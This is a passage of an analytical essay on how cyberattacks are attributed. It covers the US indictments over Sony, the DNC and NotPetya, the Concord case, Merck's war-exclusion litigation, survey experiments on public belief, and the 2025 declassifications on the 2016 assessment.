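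The indictment does not disclose how investigators obtained Yermakov's searches. They might have come from an American search company under a warrant, or from an intelligence agency that had penetrated the GRU's network. The most senior defendants are the commanders of the two units, so the indictment adds nothing about whether Putin gave an order. It also leaves out Cozy Bear, the group that had entered the DNC's network in 2015.

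### The complaint over Sony, September 2018

On 6 September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed Shields's complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The complaint accuses the same group of attacking Sony, stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and creating WannaCry. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018) described the complaint as unusually detailed for the department.

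The doubters' best non-technical argument had been that the hackers did not mention *The Interview* until December 2014. According to Shields, a Facebook account in the name "Andoson David" was researching the film by 2 September. That month it posted links to malware, presented as nude photographs of celebrities, on the pages of two of the film's actors. It also researched Mammoth Screen, a British company planning a drama series set in North Korea. In December related accounts sent malware to staff at AMC Theatres, a cinema chain due to show the film. These targets are hard to reconcile with the theory of a disgruntled Sony employee, who would have had no obvious reason to care about a British television drama.

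The complaint also suggests how the attackers got into Sony, which James Comey could not say in January 2015. On 25 September 2014 an employee received an email with a link to a supposed video, and from the next day Sony machines were contacting a Chinese address built into the malware behind the link. The later malware contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers. Marc Rogers had seen this kind of inside knowledge as a sign of an insider, whereas Shields attributes it to weeks of reconnaissance. The computer names alone fit both theories, but the email shows how an outsider could have collected them.

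Rogers had also asked for the North Korean internet addresses, and Shields partly provides them. He prints two ranges, one of 1,024 addresses held by a company in Pyongyang and a smaller one that North Korea has used but that is registered to a Chinese company. Some readers had noticed that Comey said "exclusively used by the North Koreans", not "in North Korea", and the second range shows that the difference was real. An address in the Pyongyang range scanned a Sony web server on 22 September 2014, two months before the attack became public. But Shields refers to the individual addresses only by numbered labels. He also counts some connections that went through a proxy as North Korean, and readers cannot always tell which ones.

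The evidence against Park is less direct. He worked in the Chinese city of Dalian for Chosun Expo, which Shields calls a front company for the North Korean government, and did ordinary programming for paying clients. In January 2011 a manager emailed one client Park's résumé, with a photograph and his date of birth. An email account connected with Park was the only one allowed to open an encrypted file stored by an account in the name "Kim Hyon Woo", which Shields considers an alias. Someone had used the alias account to register another account, "Andoson David". These links place Park close to the attack but do not show what he did in it. Shields acknowledges that several people shared the accounts, and he concludes only that Park was at least one of the people with access to the alias.

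An outsider could check who owned the address ranges and read any surviving public posts, and could also check the malware, since Shields prints the fingerprint of one file. Most of the argument depends on which device had opened which account, and nobody outside the investigation could check that. Shields relies partly on an unnamed foreign agency to connect Chosun Expo to Lab 110, a North Korean hacking organisation. He infers that the government approved the hackers' work partly because so few North Koreans are allowed to use the internet freely, which is reasonable but is not evidence of an order. He warns that he has not set out everything he knows, and he doesn't mention the NSA's reported access to North Korean networks.

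Even so, this is a much stronger case than the FBI made in 2014. Shields connects the Sony hackers to North Korea through their own accounts and log-ins, not just through resemblances to earlier attacks. North Korea replied that no such person as Park existed.

### The indictment over NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer, October 2020

In *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 with conspiracy, wire fraud, damaging computers and identity theft. According to Lawfare, the alleged attacks ran from November 2015 to October 2019. The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2018 had named no individuals. The prosecutors' press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), describes each man's alleged role. Security Affairs reproduced the release in *US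 charges Russia GRU intelligence officers*.

| Officer | NotPetya | 2018 Winter Olympics | Other targets or malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuriy Andrienko | Developed components | Developed components of Olympic Destroyer | |
| Sergey Detistov | Developed components | Prepared phishing emails | |
| Pavel Frolov | Developed components | | Developed components of KillDisk |
| Anatoliy Kovalev | | Wrote phishing emails to officials and athletes | Macron's party, a British defence laboratory and a Georgian media company |
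| Artem Ochichenko | | Took part in phishing the Games' partners | The Georgian parliament |
| Petr Pliskin | Developed components | Developed components of Olympic Destroyer | |

Some of these allegations fit what private researchers had already found. Kaspersky had suspected a link between NotPetya and KillDisk, and prosecutors accused Frolov of working on both. Michael Matonis of FireEye had connected the Olympics hack to the 2016 hacking of state election systems. Kovalev faces charges over both, although UPI (2020) notes that the new indictment does not mention the 2016 election.

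The accusation that Andrienko and Pliskin worked on both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer is especially useful because it connects the attacks through two officers in Moscow. That connection is harder to fake than shared code, which a forger can copy. To assess the accusation, however, an outsider would need to know how prosecutors learned who wrote which component, and the list of roles doesn't show this. The list also includes nobody who decided to release a worm that could spread far beyond Ukraine.

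Later writers have treated these charges as settling the matter. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) describes the technical attribution of NotPetya as "resolved" by the indictment. It cites three markers from the indictment, which are the use of Mimikatz, code from KillDisk, and infrastructure shared with an earlier attack on the World Anti-Doping Agency. Mimikatz is poor evidence because many groups use it. The other two are better and agree with years of published research, but a grand jury's approval does not make them findings. The paper is more careful about the chain of command, which it calls undocumented.

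### Charges without trials

None of the defendants in these three cases has stood trial. When prosecutors charged Park, officials believed he was in North Korea, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). The Market Online reported that the six officers charged in 2020 were still in Russia and unlikely to be extradited. The U.S. Department of Justice says in its press release on that case that the charges are "merely accusations" and that the defendants are presumed innocent.

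At a trial, defence lawyers could ask how the government knows what somebody typed on a server in Moscow, and bring their own experts to examine the files. Without a trial, prosecutors choose which facts to publish and nobody can make them produce the rest. They still risk embarrassment if a journalist or a defector proves them wrong, and a defendant might one day travel to a country that extradites him. These risks encourage prosecutors to be accurate, but they do not test the evidence as cross-examination would.

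The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers And One Civilian Charged For Conspiring To Hack* announced the WhisperGate charges, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information at the same time. If The Insider was right about the father of Amin Stigal, the one civilian charged, prosecutors had the right unit but misjudged who mattered in it, which is the sort of mistake a trial might catch.

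### Concord Management and the problem of secret evidence

One Russian defendant, the company Concord Management and Consulting, did answer the charges. It belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin. In February 2018 Mueller had charged thirteen Russians and three companies, including Concord, over the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg business whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election. This was an influence operation and involved no hacking of the Democrats. Prosecutors accused Concord of funding it. In May 2018 Concord's American lawyers pleaded not guilty and demanded the evidence, as any defendant may.

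Concord had little to lose, because a court cannot imprison a company and Concord had no presence in the United States. But it could learn a great deal about how the investigators worked. Prosecutors gave its lawyers documents on condition that they restrict who saw them. In January 2019, prosecutors told the court that somebody had posted more than 1,000 of the files on a website, mixed with irrelevant material, and that a Twitter user had claimed to have hacked Mueller's database.

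In 2019 the judge in the case, Dabney Friedrich, pointed out that the indictment described private conduct and did not allege that the Russian government was behind it, although Mueller's published report suggested that it was. She told prosecutors to stop publicly linking that conduct to the Russian government while the case was pending.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs the use of secrets in such a trial. Congress passed it to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless the government drops the charges. Prosecutors can privately ask the judge to let them withhold a classified document from the defence or replace it with a summary. The defence must give notice before it uses classified information. The judge then decides whether that information is relevant and admissible, and whether a substitute would give the defendant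 substantially the same ability to defend himself. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge may then dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty on the prosecution.

The act therefore protects secrets without allowing the government to convict people on evidence their lawyers cannot see. It works best when the defence wants to use the secret. When prosecutors need the secret to prove their case, a summary is a poor substitute because the defence cannot cross-examine it.

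On 16 March 2020, about three weeks before the trial, prosecutors asked to drop the charges against Concord and its sister firm, Concord Catering, and Friedrich agreed the same day. They said Concord had used the court to obtain evidence while ignoring its own obligations, such as answering subpoenas for documents, and that a conviction would bring no real punishment. They also said a trial might expose sensitive investigative methods. They added that a new decision about what was classified had reduced the evidence they could present openly, so they had to choose between a weaker case and revealing secrets. They gave the details in a classified addendum.

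The government thus asked the public to trust its reasons for dropping the case, much as it had asked for trust when making accusations. The dismissal is not evidence that Concord was innocent, since the government had good practical reasons for it and the charges against the Internet Research Agency and the thirteen individuals remained. In February 2023 Prigozhin said that he had founded the agency and managed it for a long time, which did more to confirm Mueller's account of who was behind it than two years in court had.

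If a GRU officer came to court, the same problem would arise and be harder to solve. The July 2018 indictment is so detailed partly because prosecutors did not expect to have to prove those details to a jury. The details may still be true, but the indictment's length is a poor guide to how much evidence the government would be willing to show.

### Merck and the war exclusion

NotPetya also led to civil litigation over who should pay for the damage. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion, roughly twice the highest early estimate. It had property insurance of up to $1.75 billion against "all risks", including damage to data. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. They argued that NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine and that Merck was caught up in it.

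To rely on the exclusion, the insurers had to show that the attack was "hostile or warlike action" under the policy and that a government or its agent had carried it out. In a decision published in January 2022, New Jersey trial judge Thomas Walsh ruled against them based on the policy's wording. He reasoned that courts had long applied such language to conventional warfare, and that the insurers had not changed it to warn customers that it covered cyberattacks, although they knew these were becoming more common.

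In May 2023 an appeal court upheld the ruling, with about $700 million still in dispute. The judges held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved. An attack on a company that sold accounting software to civilian customers did not qualify, whether a government or a private group was responsible. The insurers would have lost even if they had proved that the GRU wrote NotPetya, so the ruling made no finding for or against Russian responsibility.

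If the courts had read the exclusion more broadly, the attribution of NotPetya might have been tested in something close to a trial. The insurers would have needed admissible evidence, and they could not have compelled American intelligence agencies to supply it. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the hearing. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich over NotPetya in 2022.

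### How later policies deal with attribution

Insurers responded by rewriting their exclusions. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, published four model clauses on "cyber operations". The term means a state's use of computers to disrupt or damage systems in another state. The strictest clause excludes all losses from them, while others keep some cover for operations that do not seriously harm a state's functioning or security. Applying any of the clauses required a way to decide whether a state was responsible.

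Under the 2021 clauses, attribution depended mainly, but not solely, on whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and withhold payment. If the government took too long or said nothing, the insurer had to prove attribution with other available evidence.

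This would have been awkward to apply to NotPetya. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but the White House took nearly eight months, so a company with offices in both countries could have had its loss in Kyiv excluded while its loss in New Jersey remained undecided. Canada's phrase "actors in Russia" might not have counted as blaming a state. A government might also hesitate to accuse anyone if its statement would let insurers refuse its own companies' claims. The clauses gave weight to official accusations without requiring the accuser to publish any evidence, which suited insurers better than policyholders.

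In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers that stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude certain state-backed attacks and set out how the parties would attribute them. The Lloyd's Market Association revised its clauses in January 2023. In one version, the insurer and the customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them, which may include a government's formal accusation, and the insurer keeps the burden of proof. The other version has no paragraph on attribution, so in a dispute a court would have to decide who was responsible for the attack, a question the New Jersey judges had avoided.

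## What experiments and polls show about who believes an accusation

The New Jersey judges decided the Merck case without ruling on whether Russia was responsible for NotPetya. Many voters form an opinion about accusations like this even though they can't see the classified evidence. Their opinions matter to governments because sanctions or a counterattack are harder to justify if the public doubts the accusation. Political scientists study these opinions mainly with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read slightly different versions of the same story, then compare the answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike apart from what they read.

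### First impressions and familiar enemies

Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, objected that researchers had treated attribution as a technical problem for security professionals and politicians. He focused on citizens, who often can't tell who carried out an attack or even whether one took place. He argued that immediately after an attack, this uncertainty leads people to blame familiar enemies and to depend on a narrow range of interpretations from politicians, officials and other prominent people. Over time, he argued, it encourages conspiratorial thinking and weakens democratic accountability, since voters can't easily judge a government's response to an attack if they don't know who was behind it.

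The Vermont utility case illustrates the first effect. For a weekend, readers had only the officials' story that Russian hackers were after the electricity grid, and there may have been no attack at all. But prominent people disagreed over the Democratic emails. CrowdStrike blamed Russia in June 2016, and in September Trump suggested China or a 400-pound hacker. When prominent people contradict each other, a public that relies on them would divide, with each side following the politicians it already trusts.

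Blaming a familiar enemy can be reasonable, because a state that has hacked before is a more likely culprit than one that hasn't. Journalists suspected North Korea within days of the Sony hack, and the evidence that prosecutors published in 2018 supports that suspicion. But the same habit helps forgers, and the GRU relied on it when it planted North Korean clues in Olympic Destroyer.

The theory that Seth Rich leaked the Democratic emails fits Schulzke's third effect, because it spread while the government was still silent. Uncertainty can't fully explain such doubts, because the detailed charges of 2018 did not end them. Seth Rogen, for example, still did not believe that North Korea had hacked Sony. Accountability was also limited, because voters could not check the evidence for the sanctions that the United States imposed on North Korea in January 2015 and so had no independent way to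 judge whether the sanctions were deserved.

### Whose word people accept

Schulzke cites a 2016 YouGov article titled *Belief in Conspiracies Largely Depends on Political Identity*. If belief in an accusation also depends on party, the quality of the evidence may hardly matter. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022), Leal and Musgrave looked for a partisan divide in American opinion about cyberattacks. Their survey data showed one, particularly over how much of a threat Russia was in cyberspace.

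They suspected that some of this was partisan cheerleading, which means giving the answer that supports one's own side, whatever one believes. For example, a Republican who accepts that Russia stole the Democratic emails might deny it to a pollster because agreeing sounds like criticism of Trump, and would then be counted as a sceptic.

Leal and Musgrave ran two experiments to test how deep the partisan division went. In the first, respondents from both parties reacted similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution. Democrats responded differently when asked about retribution, and seemed to be avoiding endorsement of a proposal by Trump, who was president at the time. In the second experiment, respondents learned how either the intelligence agencies or independent experts had evaluated a claim. Both parties again reacted similarly, responding much more favourably to the independent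 experts. Leal and Musgrave conclude that the polarisation is superficial and looks more like cheerleading.

The similar reactions are good evidence that Democrats and Republicans can take in the same information in the same way. The case for cheerleading is weaker. A Democrat could believe an attribution but refuse to endorse Trump's proposal because they sincerely distrust him to choose the response.

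The preference for independent experts matters more for the disputes over Sony and the DNC. It suggests that Marc Rogers, writing on his own blog, had an advantage over the FBI with readers of both parties before they considered his arguments. It also supports Microsoft's and RAND's proposals for an investigator outside government, at least as a way to persuade Americans. But survey researchers can simply describe an expert as independent, while in a real dispute critics soon question that description. CrowdStrike was a private company, but the Democrats were paying it, and Norse had services to sell.

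People also seem more willing to support retaliation when politicians of both parties accept the attribution. *Assessing the publics threshold for war over cybersecurity* found this effect for a range of retaliatory measures. Good Authority's *Americans are united on retaliating against Russian cyberattacks* describes a similar experiment with a hypothetical attack. The researchers told some respondents that CIA and FBI assessments had bipartisan support, and told others that they did not. Respondents then chose among gathering more information, economic sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes against Russia. Americans of both parties supported retaliation.

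Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, who accused Russia in September 2016, were both Democrats. If these results carry over to real events, adding two Republican signatures to their statement would have increased support for a response, even without new evidence.

### How certain people need to be before they punish

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked how sure investigators must be before the public will support economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. They ran a discrete-choice experiment with 2,025 American respondents, varying several features of a scenario at once and working out from people's choices how much each feature mattered. Respondents supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain, which suggests that the public will not automatically support punishing whoever the government names.

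However, the effect of certainty depended on the suspect. Respondents gave diplomatic allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals, so doubt about an ally's guilt reduced support for retaliation more. Respondents' party also made a difference. Jardine and colleagues explain both results by arguing that people who face ambiguity fall back on their existing views of the suspected country, which partly follow party lines.

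Treating rivals differently can be reasonable, but readers can easily count the same suspicion twice. Suppose investigators say they are 60 per cent sure that China was responsible, which is odds of three to two. A reader who thinks China's record doubles those odds will get three to one, or 75 per cent. That is correct if the investigators looked only at the technical traces, but if they had already considered China's record, the probability is still 60 per cent. Governments rarely explain which they have done. The British government cited "the broader context" as well as its intelligence assessment when it blamed Russia for NotPetya, so a reader who then added Russia's history of attacking Ukraine probably counted some of it twice.

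The result also implies that a false flag should work best when it points at a country the victim already dislikes. An attack that appears to come from a rival needs less evidence to provoke a response than one that appears to come from an ally.

Delay in accusing an attacker may matter as well as doubt about who it was. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin compare three explanations of why some attacks provoke more support for retaliation than others: the means of attack, since people may react less strongly to hacking than to bombs; the amount of damage; and the attack's covertness, by which they mean how certain the attribution is and when it comes. They varied all of these in a survey experiment and argue that covertness matters most. If they are right, the American government lost public support for retaliation by waiting almost four months to make an accusation over the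 Democratic emails and nearly eight over NotPetya, even if its evidence improved in the meantime.

*Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, which used scenarios with varying features in the United States, Britain and Israel, found people reluctant to call an attack "cyberterrorism" when they did not know who the attacker was. They can still be frightened by such an attack. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Ryan Shandler, who worked on the study with Jardine and Porter, says that people faced with the unknown "conjure visions of doom".

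All of these studies measure views on punishment or labels, and neither is the same as belief. Someone may be convinced that Russia released NotPetya but oppose sanctions because they expect them to fail, or may support sanctions against Russia for other reasons and not much care whether it released NotPetya.

### Why victims are surer than bystanders

In 2007 Estonia accused Russia of a wave of cyberattacks, but officials from other NATO countries did not. In 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, while Japan and Germany said the available evidence was insufficient. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, propose that anger is part of the reason victims are surer than their allies. They doubt that the two cases can be explained by secret intelligence the victim could not share, because NATO members share a great deal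 of intelligence and Washington was trying hard to persuade Japan and Germany.

Their argument relies on earlier psychological research. Anger makes people feel certain and want somebody to blame. It also makes them examine information less carefully and dismiss whatever contradicts them. Fear, by contrast, makes people less certain and more careful. In one experiment, mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs of a crime were more likely to convict and more confident that the prosecution had enough evidence. Anger should have this effect only when the evidence is ambiguous, and not, for example, when the attacker has claimed responsibility.

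Pischedda and colleagues surveyed 402 American adults in December 2019. Everyone read about a fictional terrorist attack that had killed or injured hundreds of people, with a photograph of a wrecked building. In the story, intelligence and media reports pointed to an invented group, the Sons of Freedom, which wanted foreign troops out of its homeland, "Ruritania". The researchers randomly varied whether the attack had hit "your country" or "a foreign country" and whether the group had claimed it. About 100 people read each of the four versions. Participants then chose a culprit from a list, said how confident they were, and picked the word that best described how they felt.

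When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 per cent of those whose own country was the victim were at least somewhat confident in blaming the Sons of Freedom, compared with 34 per cent of those who read about a foreign country. When the group had claimed the attack, the victim's nationality made no significant difference. Anger was the most common feeling among those whose own country was the victim, at 33 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among those who read about a foreign country. In a statistical analysis, anger accounted for about a quarter of the gap in blame.

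The experiment supports the idea that people judge the same evidence differently when their own country is the victim, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each group had about 100 people, so with sampling error alone, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

The evidence for anger as the cause is weaker. Respondents reported their feelings after they had chosen a culprit. The researchers had a good reason for this order, since naming an emotion tends to weaken its effect on judgement, but it means some respondents may have become angry because they had just decided who was guilty. The story's wording also allows another explanation. Readers whose own country was attacked may have assumed that American agencies had investigated, and trusted them more than a foreign country's. That trust would produce the same gap without any anger, and the gap would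 also shrink once the group confessed, because readers would no longer need to rely on the agencies.

The result may not apply fully to cyberattacks. Pischedda and colleagues chose a bombing because they expected it to make people angrier than a hack would. They expect the theory to hold for cyberattacks too, and for officials as well as the public, but they tested neither. Their opening example counts against extending the theory to officials. After suicide bombers killed 17 American sailors on the USS Cole in 2000, the government suspected al-Qaeda. Presidents Clinton and Bush both had reason to be angry, but neither retaliated, because they lacked proof of who was responsible.

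If the effect holds for hacking, it might explain part of the quarrel over the DNC. The victims were Democrats, while many Republicans were bystanders or even stood to benefit. Democrats might have felt surer than Republicans on the same evidence, before either side heard from its leaders. The experiment can't confirm this, because it divided people by country, not party. Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, while Ukraine's allies waited for months, which also fits the effect. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it had good reasons to suspect Russia in addition to its anger.

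### Real attacks and real polls

Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people immediately before and after a real cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, so they could compare each person's reaction with their earlier views. They found that people interpreted the attack to fit their preconceptions, including the belief that cyberattacks are threatening. Reactions to a real attack are better evidence than reactions to an invented one, but this study concerns how dangerous the attack seemed, not who people thought was behind it.

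A poll on the SolarWinds intrusion, which experts attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, also concerned a real accusation. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *SolarWinds Hack* reports that in January 2021 most Americans knew of the hack and preferred sanctions to a retaliatory cyberattack. Democrats had been warier of Russia than Republicans for several years, but supporters of both parties agreed that a limited response was appropriate.

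The survey that Good Authority describes found a similar pattern. Almost 85 per cent of Democrats considered Russia unfriendly or an enemy, compared with 65 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans, but party made little difference to support for retaliation. This fits Leal and Musgrave's view that the division is shallower than it looks. It may also reflect the survey's design, because respondents were reacting to a hypothetical attack in which the CIA and the FBI had already named the culprit. Outside a survey, people can reject the agencies' conclusion, as Trump did in December 2016.

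These figures show how Americans regarded Russia and what they wanted their government to do. They don't show how many people believed that North Korea hacked Sony, that Russia stole the Democratic emails or that it released NotPetya, or whether the indictments of 2018 and 2020 changed anyone's mind. Measuring that change would require asking the same question, in the same words, before and after the charges.

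The wording of poll questions matters a great deal for the Democratic emails. A person could accept that the GRU stole them but doubt that Putin was trying to help Trump. This person would say yes if asked whether Russia hacked the Democrats, but might say no if asked whether Russia interfered to help Trump win. A careless reader would mistake the difference for a change of opinion. Anyone comparing polls from before and after the 2025 declassifications would face the same problem.

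"Hacking the election" is even worse, because some respondents will take it to mean changing votes. Georgia Tech notes no evidence that anyone has broken into voting machines and altered votes, but says a failed intrusion can damage public trust if the coverage is sensational. A respondent who answers yes may therefore believe something the intelligence agencies never claimed.

### The untested effect of secrecy

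Egloff thinks the details the FBI released about the Sony attack weakened its case, while Rid and Buchanan expect detail to make an accuser more credible. The experiments do not settle this dispute because they did not compare people who saw published evidence with people who heard only that it was secret. They varied who endorsed an accusation, how certain it was, when it was made, whom it named and which country was the victim.

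Leal and Musgrave's result about independent experts has at least two explanations. Respondents may have assumed that the experts had checked the evidence, or they may have thought that experts had less reason to lie than spies. If they assumed the experts had checked the evidence, a government could gain credibility by privately showing its files to outside experts. This would help less if respondents trusted the experts for having less reason to lie, because experts who depend on the government for access would start to look like part of it.

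A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give four groups the same accusation with the same stated confidence. The first group would read nothing more, the second would read that the evidence must stay secret to protect sources, and the third would see server addresses and a comparison of code. The fourth would see the same technical details followed by a critic's objections, which is roughly what happened after the FBI's statement on Sony. If the third group believed the accusation more than the first, but the fourth believed it less, that would suggest that detail persuades people until somebody disputes it. Egloff would then be partly right, and so would Rid and Buchanan.

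Even that experiment would need participants from outside the United States. Most of these studies surveyed only Americans, but the governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya also wanted to convince people in other countries, many of whom have less reason to trust the CIA. The researchers would also need to question the same people again some months later, because Schulzke expects conspiratorial thinking to develop over time, and a single survey taken minutes after people learn of an attack can't detect that.

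## The 2016 finding reopened, 2017 to 2026

The intelligence agencies' January 2017 assessment combined three conclusions about the Democratic emails: Russian intelligence had broken into the DNC's network, the GRU had leaked what it took, and Putin had wanted to help Trump. The evidence behind these conclusions came out gradually over the next nine years, in court filings, testimony and declassified reviews. Critics often treated a new item as a reason to doubt all three, though most items concerned only one.

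### Copying speeds

On 24 July 2017 Veteran Intelligence Professionals for Sanity, a group of former American intelligence officers, claimed in an open memo to President Trump that someone with physical access to the DNC's computers had copied the data and then doctored it to incriminate Russia. The best-known signatory, William Binney, had been a technical director at the NSA. The group relied on a pseudonymous analyst called the Forensicator, who had studied an archive that Guccifer 2.0 released in September 2016. The archive's time stamps suggested that on 5 July 2016 someone had copied 1,976 megabytes in 87 seconds, or 22.7 megabytes per second. The group argued that this was too fast for a download across the Atlantic but about right for a USB stick.

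The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The rate equals about 182 megabits per second, which was fast for a home connection in 2016 but ordinary between rented servers in data centres. Prosecutors later alleged that the GRU had rented such a server in Illinois. More importantly, the time stamps show only when someone last copied the files. A hacker who downloaded them slowly in the spring and moved them to another disk in July would have left the same stamps. The stamps also matched American eastern time, but anyone can change a computer's clock. The archive did not contain the emails that WikiLeaks published, so even proof that an insider had copied the files would not have explained the main leak.

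Several members of the group publicly disagreed with the memo. Binney nevertheless met Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, in October 2017. The following year the journalist Duncan Campbell reported in Computer Weekly that Binney now accepted that the data did not show where the copying had taken place. Specialists could find the mistake because the archive was public.

### The server in Ukraine

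The story about a hidden server was harder to test because it kept changing. In April 2017 Trump told the Associated Press he had heard that CrowdStrike belonged to a very rich Ukrainian. In a phone call on 25 July 2019, he asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into CrowdStrike and said of the server, "they say Ukraine has it". The call contributed to his first impeachment.

CrowdStrike is a Californian company whose shares began trading on an American stock exchange the month before the call. One of its founders, Dmitri Alperovitch, was born in Moscow, not Ukraine. There was also no single server to hide. The DNC said in a 2018 lawsuit that it had to take more than 140 servers out of service, and CrowdStrike had given the FBI copies of hard drives. Tom Bossert, Trump's former homeland security adviser, called the theory "completely debunked".

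CrowdStrike had made a mistake about Ukraine, but in a different report. In December 2016 it claimed that Fancy Bear had infected an app used by Ukrainian artillery crews, and that Ukraine had lost over 80 per cent of one type of howitzer. The research institute whose figures it had used objected, and in March 2017 CrowdStrike reduced the estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent. CrowdStrike had offered the app as further evidence that Fancy Bear worked for the GRU, so the error slightly weakened that argument, but it did not affect the evidence from the malware found at the DNC.

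### Shawn Henry's testimony

Shawn Henry, the CrowdStrike executive, testified privately to the House Intelligence Committee in December 2017, and the transcript came out in May 2020. He said CrowdStrike had not recorded the files leaving the network. He was uncertain only about the theft, not about who had been inside the network, but some commentators took his remark as an admission that there had been no hack.

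His testimony does raise a fair question about CrowdStrike's explanation that the record was missing because victims usually call investigators too late. According to special counsel Robert Mueller's report, GRU officers took the emails between about 25 May and 1 June 2016, when CrowdStrike had already been working for the committee for several weeks. The explanation therefore does not fit this theft. CrowdStrike may not have had sensors in the right place, which would be a reason to criticise its work but not evidence of a different culprit.

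Mueller's investigators could also seek evidence from the American computers the GRU had rented, so he did not need CrowdStrike to have seen the files leave. Even so, he wrote that the officers "appear to have stolen" the emails, more cautious wording than most news reports used. Henry's transcript had stayed secret for almost two and a half years, which made an ordinary gap in the evidence look like something officials had hidden.

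### What Mueller and the Senate concluded

Mueller's report, published with redactions in April 2019, supported all three conclusions. It attributed the intrusion and the leak to the GRU, and said the Russian government expected to benefit from a Trump presidency and worked to secure one. It also said that Julian Assange's statements about Seth Rich falsely implied that Rich was the source. Mueller did not find enough evidence to charge a criminal conspiracy between Trump's campaign and Russia. That finding concerned whether the campaign helped Russia and did not clear Russia of the hacking, although Trump's supporters often cited it as if it did.

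Mueller had the messages between Guccifer 2.0 and WikiLeaks but could not rule out that intermediaries had also delivered stolen documents by hand. This leaves some doubt about how the files reached WikiLeaks, but not much about where they came from.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican majority, examined the assessment and called it "a sound intelligence product" in its *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018). It thought the NSA's lower confidence about Putin's aims reflected a genuine analytic difference. The committee had interviewed senior officers and reviewed the analysts' procedures, but acknowledged that it had to trust that the agencies had reported their most sensitive information accurately.

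The fourth volume of the committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in April 2020, reviewed the assessment in more detail and again supported it, though long passages are blacked out. In the fifth volume, published that August, the committee concluded that Putin had ordered the hacking and leaking, and that one of Moscow's aims was to help Trump once he was the presumptive nominee. Senators from both parties endorsed these findings, which makes the findings better evidence than a report by either party alone. But the committee got most of its secret material from the agencies it was reviewing, so its review was not fully independent.

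House Republicans had reached a different conclusion about Putin's motive. In a 2018 report, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), they said most of the assessment "held up to scrutiny" but that the agencies had not used proper methods to judge Putin's strategic intentions. The agencies refused to let them describe the supposed flaws in public because the material was highly classified. Readers therefore could not tell whether the Republicans had good reasons for their objection.

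### The documents of 2025

The reasons came out in 2025, during Trump's second term. CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), dated 26 June. On 18 July Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, published more than 100 pages of files along with ODNI's *New Evidence of Obama Administration Conspiracy to Subvert President Trump’s 2016 Victory* (2025). On 23 July she released the House Republicans' full report, which she summarised in ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025). In August she released emails between intelligence chiefs, which ODNI announced in *DNI Clapper to NSA Director Rogers* (2025).

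| Material | The intrusion | The leak | Putin's motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA review | Not disputed | Not disputed | Confidence that he "aspired" to help Trump should have been moderate, not high |
| Files of 18 July | Not disputed | Early doubts at the FBI and NSA, in September 2016 | An FBI request, also in September 2016, to soften a sentence on Russia's intent |
| House report | Accepted | Accepted, including that Putin ordered it | Disputes that he preferred Trump or aspired to help him win |
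| Emails released in August | Not disputed | Not disputed | Concerns about the process, not a rival conclusion |

The CIA's reviewers explained why the NSA had been less confident than the other agencies. In the first draft, one finding covered three Russian goals: to undermine faith in the election, to damage Clinton and to help Trump. Several high-quality sources supported the first two. For the third, the analysts emphasised a single highly classified CIA report. At a meeting on 19 December 2016, the NSA and a few others objected to expressing "high confidence" in the third goal because the sources were few, nothing corroborated them, and another interpretation was possible. The analysts then made the third goal a separate judgement, in which the NSA expressed "moderate" confidence.

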